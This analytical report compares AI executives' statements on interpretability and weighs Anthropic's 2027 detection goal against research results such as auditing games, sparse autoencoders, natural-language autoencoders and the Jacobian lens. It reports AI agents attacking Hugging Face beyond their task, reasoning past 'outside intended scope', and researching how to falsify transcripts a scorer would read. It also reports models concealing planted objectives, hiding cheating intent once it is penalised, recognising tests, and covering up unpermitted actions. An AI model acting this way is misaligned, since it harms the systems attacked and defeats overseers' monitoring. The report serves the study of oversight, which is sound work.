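In 2025 he had wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, but he now wanted binding rules modelled on aviation. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government would be able to block any model that failed.

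He does not say how a tester would establish that a model might escape control. In January he had argued that a model's ability to recognise a test makes all pre-release testing "much more uncertain". A testing law would need to address that problem, and he had been recommending white-box methods for it. A footnote may explain why he left the method open. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. A law that required a scan of every model's features in 2026 could easily have the same result.

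Amodei's case for chip controls also changed. In 2025 he argued that a lead over China would buy time for interpretability. In June 2026 he defended the controls by arguing that powerful AI will decide military and economic strength and could make repression permanent, reasons that do not depend on interpretability.

### What the extra time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying, and believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and developers used it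 to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four areas that Amodei says would benefit from the extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. In her paraphrase, interpretability is something like an fMRI scan of an AI's brain, and she reports no deadline for it.

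Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because of the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors, and because of an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could observe both developments from the outside. In 2025 he had doubted that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, and had expected interpretability to be the most likely source of it. White-box methods may explain such an incident afterwards, but in this case the agents' actions raised the alarm.

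Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He makes the proposal for other reasons, but it could matter for interpretability. Claude's parameters are not public, so outsiders need that kind of access to check Anthropic's account of what happens inside Claude. Amodei concedes, in a line Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's reports. Ball complains that all four areas produce knowledge that "stays inside the building". That is too strong a description of interpretability, since Anthropic publishes a good deal of its research. Her narrower point holds, because the company decides which findings to publish and its customers seldom see them in the documentation they read.

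In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentioned interpretability in only one clause, though a prominent one. Amodei wrote that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He then proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Interpretability was not one of them, which fits his 2025 view that lawmakers should not require it.

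Anthropic's own researchers have changed direction, which may explain some of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That is closer to the 2027 goal, which requires only detection, than to the "MRI for AI" that Amodei forecast for the 2030s. Even if the work succeeds, some of it may arrive after the goal's date, since eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028. Lindsey is a researcher, so his post is evidence about the company rather than about its chief executive. Amodei no longer bases his argument on the goal, though he has not said in these essays that he has given it up.

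### Amodei in conversation

In interviews, Amodei has cited interpretability to support Anthropic's credentials. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, a month before the essay, he explained why he and his colleagues had left OpenAI to found their own company. Among his first examples of Anthropic's commitment to building AI the right way was its early investment in mechanistic interpretability, which he brought up without being asked about the field.

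Amodei also discussed interpretability at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Asked about the danger of deceptive models, he said Anthropic had pioneered the practice of looking inside a model to learn why it does what it does, as neuroscientists do with the brain. He noted that he and Hassabis, who was on stage with him, both had a background in neuroscience.

It is unclear whether Amodei discussed interpretability in several of his other 2026 interviews, because their summaries don't mention it. The description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* lists scaling, the spread of AI through the economy, computing costs, profits, regulation and competition with China. The summary in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) is about the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), from the Chinese business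 news site Huxiu, summarises his safety views on military red lines, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and checks on corporate power. He may have discussed interpretability briefly in any of these interviews, but the people who summarised them did not consider it a main point.

According to Huxiu's Chinese interview summary, *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is the only reliable path to safe and controllable AI. The sentence appears in bold in a list of key points, without quotation marks, so the wording belongs to whoever wrote the list. Huxiu dates the interview to January 2026 and the video's release to 16 May.

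This report does not grade the line because it should not be attributed to Amodei without his English words. In the same month as the recording, he published an essay that listed interpretability as the second of four defences against autonomy risks and argued for "several different, independent ways" of obtaining safety. His published views do match the point Huxiu gives just before the line, that testing a model only by talking to it is dangerous because an advanced model can conceal how it works. He may well have said something about the only way to check for concealment, which the summary then broadened. Even Nanda, an expert in the field, had read the same claim into the 2025 essay and had to correct himself.

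### Hassabis and the brain scanner

Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether anyone could find the place in a neural network that improves when a model gets better at both language and code. Hassabis answered that the techniques for analysing models were not yet sophisticated enough and that much more research was needed. He said he sometimes called this kind of analysis "virtual brain analytics", and compared it to scanning a real brain with fMRI or recording from a single cell. He praised Olah's work and said he was encouraging friends in computational neuroscience to apply their skills to large models.

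The statement is now mainly of historical interest because it came before Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and a year before the circuit tracing behind the Dallas experiment. Hassabis was also answering a direct question, but he went well beyond it. He had a pet name for the field and tried to recruit his friends to it, so he had probably thought about it before.

Of Hassabis's two instruments, an fMRI scan follows blood flow through regions that each contain huge numbers of neurons, while single-cell recording follows one neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work at something like the coarser scale, and mechanistic researchers began with something like the finer one. Hassabis's term "virtual brain analytics" covers both, so he was not favoring either scale.

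In April 2025, four days before Amodei's essay, CBS broadcast an interview with Hassabis on *60 Minutes*. The presenter, Scott Pelley, suggested that people would worry about systems that pick up abilities nobody programmed. Hassabis agreed, and said the challenge was to make sure that people understand what is in the knowledge these systems build up. He volunteered this remark about the inside of models, but it was short and general. The evidence gathered here includes no statement by Hassabis on interpretability from 2026. He is among the executives who care about the subject, but his public statements do not amount to a campaign.

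A background in neuroscience seems to shape how both he and Amodei talk. For his doctorate in biophysics, Amodei recorded from networks of neurons. In January 2026 he described interpretability as matching a model's "neurons" and "synapses" to stimuli and behaviour, much as scientists study animal brains. Both men think that people can measure the brain with the right instruments, and that a model is easier to measure.

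Executives from other backgrounds have used the brain to make nearly the opposite point. In April 2023 Pichai told *60 Minutes* that people in his field call part of these systems a "black box" and cannot quite tell why a model said something or got it wrong. When Pelley asked why Google had released a product it did not fully understand, Pichai replied that he didn't think people fully understand how a human mind works either. Altman made the same comparison a year later. Four men are too few to prove anything about the influence of an executive's training, and journalists with no neuroscience background also write about brain scans for AI. Still, Hassabis's neuroscience background probably explains why he names particular instruments, though it does less to explain why he thinks the problem matters.

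### Altman in Geneva

On 30 May 2024 Altman spoke by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a United Nations event. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him and asked how well OpenAI understood what goes on inside its models. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said. Thompson then asked whether that was an argument against releasing new and more powerful models.

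Altman did not think so. He said that people generally consider the existing systems safe and robust. He added that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron, yet people can follow rules, and others can ask them to explain their thinking. He also said that the more developers understand about what happens in their models, the better, and that this understanding could be part of how they make and verify safety claims.

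Altman's comparison reflects how most people deal with one another. A patient trusts a surgeon without a scan of the surgeon's brain, but that trust rests on the surgeon's years of supervised practice, a licence that a board can take away, and a nature much like the patient's own. A new model has little of this. Asking a model for its reasons is also less reliable than he implied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition, it described the schoolbook method, which it had not used. The comparison shows that a developer can have some grounds for confidence without interpretability, but not that those grounds are enough for systems more capable than the people who check them.

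The Geneva answer is graded "answered" and is candid, but it contains little about OpenAI's research. A week later the company published work with sparse autoencoders that had found 16 million features in GPT-4. Altman could have announced that work in Geneva.

Since then he seems to have said little about what happens inside models. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, he wrote that the industry must solve the alignment problem but did not mention interpretability. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Musk both welcomed Amodei's plan to slow down. Amodei proposed using the time partly for interpretability, so their support helps it indirectly, but a person can favour a slower pace without having an opinion about features and circuits.

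### Pachocki and readable reasoning

OpenAI's leaders have talked more about reading what their models write. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote on X in July 2025 that he was "extremely excited" about the potential of chain-of-thought "faithfulness & interpretability". He said it had influenced the design of OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with the first, o1-preview. In his view, as systems spend longer on hard problems, people need some way to monitor the process that leads to an answer.

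Pachocki uses the word "interpretability", but this report does not count his post as a statement about it because reading a chain of thought is a black-box method. He has a serious argument for that method as a rival way to get some of the same benefits.

The argument is that if OpenAI scores a model only on its final answer, training doesn't reward the model for making its written reasoning look good, so the reasoning may reflect what led to the answer. If engineers penalised suspicious thoughts, the model could lower the penalty by no longer writing them down. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model under such a penalty kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped stating its intention to cheat. The company also hides the raw reasoning from users, partly so that it doesn't have to make the text presentable.

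In a broadcast with Altman in October 2025, Pachocki said the policy leaves part of the model's reasoning free from supervision. He called the approach promising but fragile, and said it came with no guarantee. His rule is essentially Amodei's rule about keeping scans out of training, applied to a different kind of evidence, and both rules depend on the developer's restraint.

More capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, even if nobody penalises the written reasoning, and this would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has itself reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that continues, OpenAI will need white-box methods more than its leaders' public statements suggest. For now, the leaders of both companies say they want to see how their models think, but they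 emphasise different things.

### Musk, Suleyman, Nadella and Meta

Musk has raised the subject at least once. In a long interview with Patel in February 2026, he said, unprompted, that developers need to look inside the mind of an AI, and he praised Anthropic, a competitor, for its work on this. He wanted tools like a programmer's debugger that would trace a mistake to the stage of training where it originated. The subject took up a small part of the interview, which was largely about rockets, chips and energy.

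Before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman addressed the subject in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar while running the start-up Inflection AI. He says that nobody, including engineers, can look inside a neural network and explain precisely why it made a given prediction. He treats this as one of several features that make AI hard to contain, but interpretability is not central to his remedies. The evidence for this report includes no later statement by him on the subject.

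The closest Nadella has come to discussing interpretability is an essay he wrote for *Slate* in June 2016. He argued that people should know how AI works and what its rules are, and asked for "intelligible machines". He was calling for explainability in the broad sense, and the essay predates large language models. He has made no comparable statement since.

Meta's leaders say the least about interpretability in the texts examined. Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, promises rigour about safety but does not mention interpretability. A year earlier, he had defended the release of Meta's model weights by arguing that open systems are safer because many people can scrutinise them. Open weights let outsiders use the white-box methods that interpretability research needs, but Zuckerberg did not mention that research. This comparison includes no statement on interpretability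 by Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work. Because so few texts were examined, this absence is more a gap in the evidence than a sign of indifference. Still, the evidence does not support describing interpretability as a talking point of American AI executives in general.

### The investors who thought it solved

In late 2023 some American investors claimed that the interpretability problem had been solved. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee studying large language models that advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and others made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. In both cases the claim supported an argument against restrictions on open models.

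Interpretability researchers rejected the claim, and they were right. In the autumn of 2023, the best results with sparse autoencoders came from very small models. Researchers could not explain how a leading commercial model produced an ordinary sentence, and publishing a model's parameters did not change that, because the difficulty lies in interpreting them. Altman contradicted the investors in Geneva about half a year later, and he had no commercial reason to make his own product seem less well understood than it was.

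The investors do not run AI laboratories, so this comparison of company heads excludes their letters. The letters are still evidence against explaining the difference by American business culture as a whole, because others in the industry that produced Amodei's essay told a parliament in a formal submission that there was nothing left to explain.

### The American statements compared

The table leaves out the ungraded interviews and the investors. "Not counted" marks a statement that is about explainability or written reasoning.

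| Speaker | Date | Occasion | Grade | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations interview | Volunteered | Early investment in the field shows Anthropic's commitment |
| Amodei | April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Prepared | Interpretability should detect most model problems by 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Davos panel | Volunteered | Anthropic pioneered looking inside models, as neuroscientists study brains |
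| Amodei | January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Prepared | It is one of four defences and can check whether training worked |
| Amodei | June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Absent | Outside parties should test powerful models |
| Amodei | September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Prepared | It is one of four areas that would gain from a slower pace, in Ball's account |
| Amodei | November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Prepared | Control of a model depends partly on seeing inside it |
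| Hassabis | February 2024 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Answered | "Virtual brain analytics" needs much more research |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Volunteered | People must understand what is in the knowledge models build up |
| Altman | May 2024 | AI for Good summit, Geneva | Answered | OpenAI has not solved interpretability, but this is no reason to stop releases |
| Altman | June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Absent | The industry must solve alignment |
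| Altman | September 2026 | Line in Axios | Absent | Nobody fully understands AI's consequences |
| Pachocki | July 2025 | Post on X | Not counted | Unsupervised written reasoning helps people monitor models |
| Pachocki | October 2025 | OpenAI broadcast | Not counted | The approach is promising but fragile |
| Pichai | April 2023 | *60 Minutes* | Unclear, as the edited broadcast omits the question | Part of the system is a black box |
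| Musk | February 2026 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Volunteered | Developers need tools to trace a model's mistakes |
| Suleyman | September 2023 | *The Coming Wave* | Prepared | Engineers cannot explain a network's particular predictions |
| Nadella | June 2016 | Essay in *Slate* | Not counted | People need intelligible machines |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* | Absent | Meta will be rigorous about safety |
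| Wang | – | – | No statement found | – |

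## Laboratory results measured against the 2027 goal

As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not met its goal, but the deadline is still either a few weeks or just over a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". Researchers have built better interpretability tools since the essay, and Anthropic now uses them to assess its models before release. But researchers have tested these tools mostly on flaws they planted themselves, so it is hard to say what share of a model's real problems the tools would catch.

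### The auditing game

The red-team exercise in Amodei's essay comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They needed a flaw that they understood completely but that auditors would not guess, and they found one in the way companies train chatbots. During training, a second model called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

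The red team wrote documents describing dozens of invented biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. It trained the model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so the researchers describe it as having a hidden objective, pleasing reward models, and not just a set of bad habits. The red team also trained the model not to reveal this objective when asked.

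Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the red team had trained it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The result is weaker evidence for white-box methods than it seems, because the three successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training documents. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the model's biases. A feature related to reward models is a useful clue, but so are training documents that describe the biases in plain English. No team had the parameters without the documents, so the result doesn't show how much the parameters alone helped, or whether any of the three teams would have failed without interpretability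 tools.

A company auditing its own model has the training data, so the access was realistic in that respect. The flaw was less realistic, because if a model picked up a disposition to deceive by accident, an auditor would find no document in the training data that explained it.

### Google DeepMind's negative results and change of direction

In March 2025, the same month, Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, the work that led it to lower the priority of sparse autoencoders. The researchers gave the method a job that companies actually have, which is spotting users' messages with harmful intent, and compared it with a linear probe. A probe of this kind multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold b:

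w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > b.

The other classifiers could use only features from a sparse autoencoder, and some versions used just one feature. The ordinary probe worked almost perfectly, even on jailbreak attempts unlike any in its training examples. The feature-based classifiers did noticeably worse on those attempts. One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, and the part it loses may contain information useful for classification.

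The task suited the probe because training one requires labelled examples, and engineers have plenty of harmful messages. They have no examples of a kind of deception that nobody has discovered yet, which matters for the 2027 goal. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find a concept that no one thought to look for. The negative results neither rule out that use nor show that it works.

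In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues went further and announced their team's "strategic pivot" away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Under their "pragmatic interpretability", researchers choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with checkable answers that stand in for the real one. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but for a fixed time and with a proxy task at the end to check whether they have learned anything.

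Nanda's main example, which he discussed in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), is an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used steering to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief that it was in a test. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity, or subtracting one, while the model runs. A common way to get the pattern is to average the activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look real, then subtract one average from the other. This takes an afternoon, much less work than mapping millions of features, and Nanda said it did better than the complex methods in this case.

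One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. This is a good reason for some people to keep doing basic research. It is a weak objection to a team choosing what to do before 2027, because the team can't rely on discoveries with unpredictable uses to meet a deadline.

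Nanda has also lowered his expectations. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's pessimism counts for more than an outsider's because he helped found the field.

The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, nine months after losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. The release is a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, and Axios describes it as the largest open set of such tools so far. The company says researchers can use it to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Outsiders may get more from the tools than the company's own team would, because training sparse autoencoders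 for a whole family of models takes more computing power than most university groups have.

### Internal readings in Anthropic's assessments

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was Anthropic's most striking use of internal readings in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026, its researchers had a new instrument that produces sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in a snapshot x of the model's activity and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the snapshot:

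x → text → x̂.

Training rewards the pair when x̂ is close to x. To do well, the verbalizer has to put into words whatever the reconstructor needs.

This procedure doesn't reward a text for being true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could end up using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the texts read as plausible accounts of the model's state, and that they became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. For example, the texts could mention a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it. The method can still make up details, so the researchers checked their main cases with independent techniques.

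The most important finding from the Opus 4.6 audit was that the model sometimes represented itself as being in a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why this matters with a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and comes across compromising information about the engineer. If Claude doesn't blackmail the engineer, the testers can credit its values only if it didn't recognise the scenario as a test, and its chain of thought may not show whether it did.

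Here interpretability gave the auditors information that the outputs did not contain, which was the aim of the Roadmap's February target. However, the discovery was about the quality of the test: it gave auditors reason to put less trust in a reassuring result, but did not show how the model would behave outside a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a benchmark resembling the auditing game, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. This partly addresses the doubt about the 2025 game, where every winning team had the training data. The result is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can help an auditor find an unwanted objective, though researchers had again planted the objective.

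### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic announced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. For each point in a model's processing, the lens lists words meant to name the concepts the model is working with at that moment, whether or not the model ever writes them.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every word or word fragment has a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer updates. Call the vector at an intermediate layer h and the vector at the last layer h_last. To choose its next word, the model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary:

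scores = W · norm(h_last).

The word with the highest score is the most likely to come next. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this step to an intermediate vector, as though the model had stopped early. At early layers this often produces nonsense, because the numbers there don't yet have the meaning they have in the final layer.

The Jacobian lens adds a translation. For a given piece of text, researchers calculate how much each number in h_last would change if they nudged each number in h. The grid of answers is called a Jacobian. They repeat the calculation at a large number of positions and average the grids to get a single matrix J for each layer. The reading is then

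scores = W · norm(J h),

and the highest-scoring words are the ones that the intermediate state tends to push the model towards saying. The averaging matters because one Jacobian reflects what a state does in one particular passage. An average over many passages picks out what the state makes the model inclined to say in general, even if the passage at hand never gives it occasion to.

A toy model with two numbers per layer shows what the translation does. Suppose the last layer's first number favours "and" and its second favours "Texas". At an intermediate layer the vector is (3, 1), so the logit lens gives "and". If the average Jacobian has rows (0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), multiplying gives 0.1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 0.3 for the first number and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for the second, so the Jacobian lens gives "Texas". The results differ because the later layers turn the first number into evidence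 for "Texas", which the logit lens doesn't account for.

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether these readings matter to the model's behaviour. They took their criteria from the "global workspace" theory in neuroscience, which separates the few things a person can report and reason about from automatic processing. They had searched only for representations the model could put into words, but found that these also had the other properties they were testing for. The words neither repeated the input nor predicted the next word.

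Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment on a model reading Spanish. The model uses the fact that the text is Spanish both to process the language and to answer questions about it. When researchers interfered with the representation that the lens had found, the model could no longer report the fact or reason with it, but it still processed Spanish normally.

This is evidence that the lens shows what the model reasons with. But the model kept using a fact after the researchers had removed it from the part they could read, so the lens doesn't show everything the model uses. A dangerous plan with several steps would probably need the readable part, while a harmful habit might run automatically, as the Spanish did, and an auditor using only the lens could miss it.

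Other researchers have checked some of this. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outsider to write, distinguishes between the model's actual "cognitive space" and the space that the lens reads, which researchers hope approximates it. *JLence*, an independent reproduction that runs on a laptop, rebuilt the method from its description for small Qwen and Gemma models and confirmed the calculation to within 1 or 2%. That is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle whether the words name what the model is really computing.

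Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the first version of the lens also had a noise problem, because some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. Their improved "J++ lens" sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and recombines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as the "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. They ask readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This substantial repair came three months after the original method, which is quick but also suggests how new the lens is.

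### Reasoning that models do not write down

Lindsey's update of 3 December gives evidence that models are writing down their thinking less, which increases the need for internal readings. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the two leading American developers have reported the same trend in their newest models.

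If a model needs to write out ten steps to plan a cyberattack, a monitor has ten chances to notice. If a later model can do eight of those steps internally, the monitor has only two chances, even if the later model is no less honest.

In its *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, the British government's AI Security Institute also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The primer defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

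The worst incident of 2026 shows that written reasoning is still very useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, one of them wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. People could understand this reasoning without a sparse autoencoder. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which was not running on those agents, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

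Henry, who builds interpretability tools himself, points out what the investigators lacked. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had believed that a scorer would read those transcripts and had researched how to falsify them. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones. It could not question the main model involved. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions interpretability.

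Henry thinks the model "went unread", and he is right that investigators would have liked evidence that the agents could not edit. But he concedes that the tools might not have worked. Seven months earlier, Nanda's team had written that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents working in complex environments. The incident is a better argument for turning on the monitors that companies already have than for any particular white-box method.

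According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the December update, Anthropic considers white-box monitoring not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team thinks it can already help find problems that black-box monitoring might miss, and warn when something in a model's internal reasoning looks abnormal. Monitoring a model at work is harder than auditing it before release, because the monitor has to run quickly and use little compute, so the statement doesn't settle whether audits are reliable. The assessment is still modest, and it came within a month of the earlier reading of the deadline.

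### Anthropic's new priorities and its Roadmap

Lindsey says his team has turned towards work that should matter within 6 to 18 months because of what the rest of the company now needs. Besides the decline of readable reasoning, he cites cases in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody has to explain this behaviour, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation drove the decision. Lindsey calls these natural questions for interpretability.

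His team has therefore put much effort into forensic work, including investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents and of an incident during cyber testing by AISI. In October, Anthropic also published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

Sina describes how researchers look for a root cause. They change parts of the context to see whether the behaviour goes away, run the model repeatedly from the same point, examine its internal activity, and try to locate the components responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress with that last step. Changing the context and rerunning the model are black-box methods that any careful tester could use, so when an investigation succeeds, it is not obvious how much interpretability contributed, as was also the case with the auditing game.

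An investigation of this kind also starts from a known problem. Explaining why a model attacked a server is valuable and may help engineers prevent it from happening again. But the 2027 goal is to detect problems, and in these cases the model's behaviour had already revealed them. The part of the new programme most relevant to the goal is monitoring the reasoning that models don't write down. The team has also kept doing basic research on how models think and how training in one setting affects behaviour in others. Lindsey wants this research partly so that Anthropic can anticipate how future training will shape a model's alignment.

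Nanda's and Lindsey's teams have made similar changes a year apart, and neither team's main near-term aim is now a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The slower "MRI for AI" forecast therefore looks less likely to come true through the mechanistic methods Amodei had in mind.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard," according to Axios. He said that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

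Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of dated safety targets, has had no interpretability target since October. When Anthropic retired the last one, it pointed to its recent system cards to show that it was using interpretability. But interpretability findings in a system card can merely confirm what behavioural tests had already found. They added something new in the Opus 4.6 audit, but Anthropic didn't say in its closing note how often that happens.

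Under the retired target, Anthropic also promised to test the audits themselves by running them on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign so that they know in advance what an audit should find. It ran such exercises, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. The shortfall is important here because these exercises would have produced something like a detection rate.

The remaining commitment under the alignment heading is to keep Claude's public constitution up to date. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, Anthropic says it expects to be consistently carrying out "systematic alignment audits" by the time AI can automate the work of whole research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The Roadmap does not specify how much of an audit should depend on looking inside the model.

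Outsiders have had little opportunity to check any of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's August case that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm through misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. With only the report, a reviewer can judge whether the argument makes sense but can't repeat a measurement. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators deeper access, and a proposal on how governments could support such access is due on 15 December.

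### From planted flaws to unknown ones

An invented example shows what an auditor could and could not learn from a detection rate if Anthropic, or anyone else, had one. A company tests 1,000 models, of which 20 have a hidden problem. The test catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No hidden problem | 49 | 931 | 980 |
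| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The test finds 18 of the 20 problems, which meets the goal of "most." It also raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. Sound models outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Under Amodei's wording of the goal, the test could fairly be called reliable because it misses so few problems, or unreliable because nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false.

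A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the company applies another test with the same error rates to the 67 flagged models and acts only when both agree. On average, it keeps about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so around 87% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, about 4 of the 20 bad models now get through instead of 2. This is the statistical case for checking readings with other techniques, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The case is weaker if the techniques tend to make the same mistakes.

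All of this assumed the 90% figure. In practice, researchers would have to measure it on planted problems, and for several reasons it would not carry over to unknown ones.

Small experiments leave wide uncertainty even for planted flaws, and the 2025 game had only one. A tool that misses a fraction m of flaws has a (1 − m)²⁰ chance of finding all 20 flaws planted in a test, which is still 5% when m is about 14%. A perfect score on 20 flaws therefore does not rule out a tool that misses one flaw in eight.

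More experiments would narrow that range, but they would not make planted flaws representative of flaws that arise on their own. Researchers can plant only flaws they can imagine. They usually do it with a short burst of training aimed at one behaviour, which may leave a clearer trace inside the model than a tendency that builds up gradually over training. The auditors also know there is something to find, so they will keep looking for longer than a team with a release date and no particular reason for suspicion.

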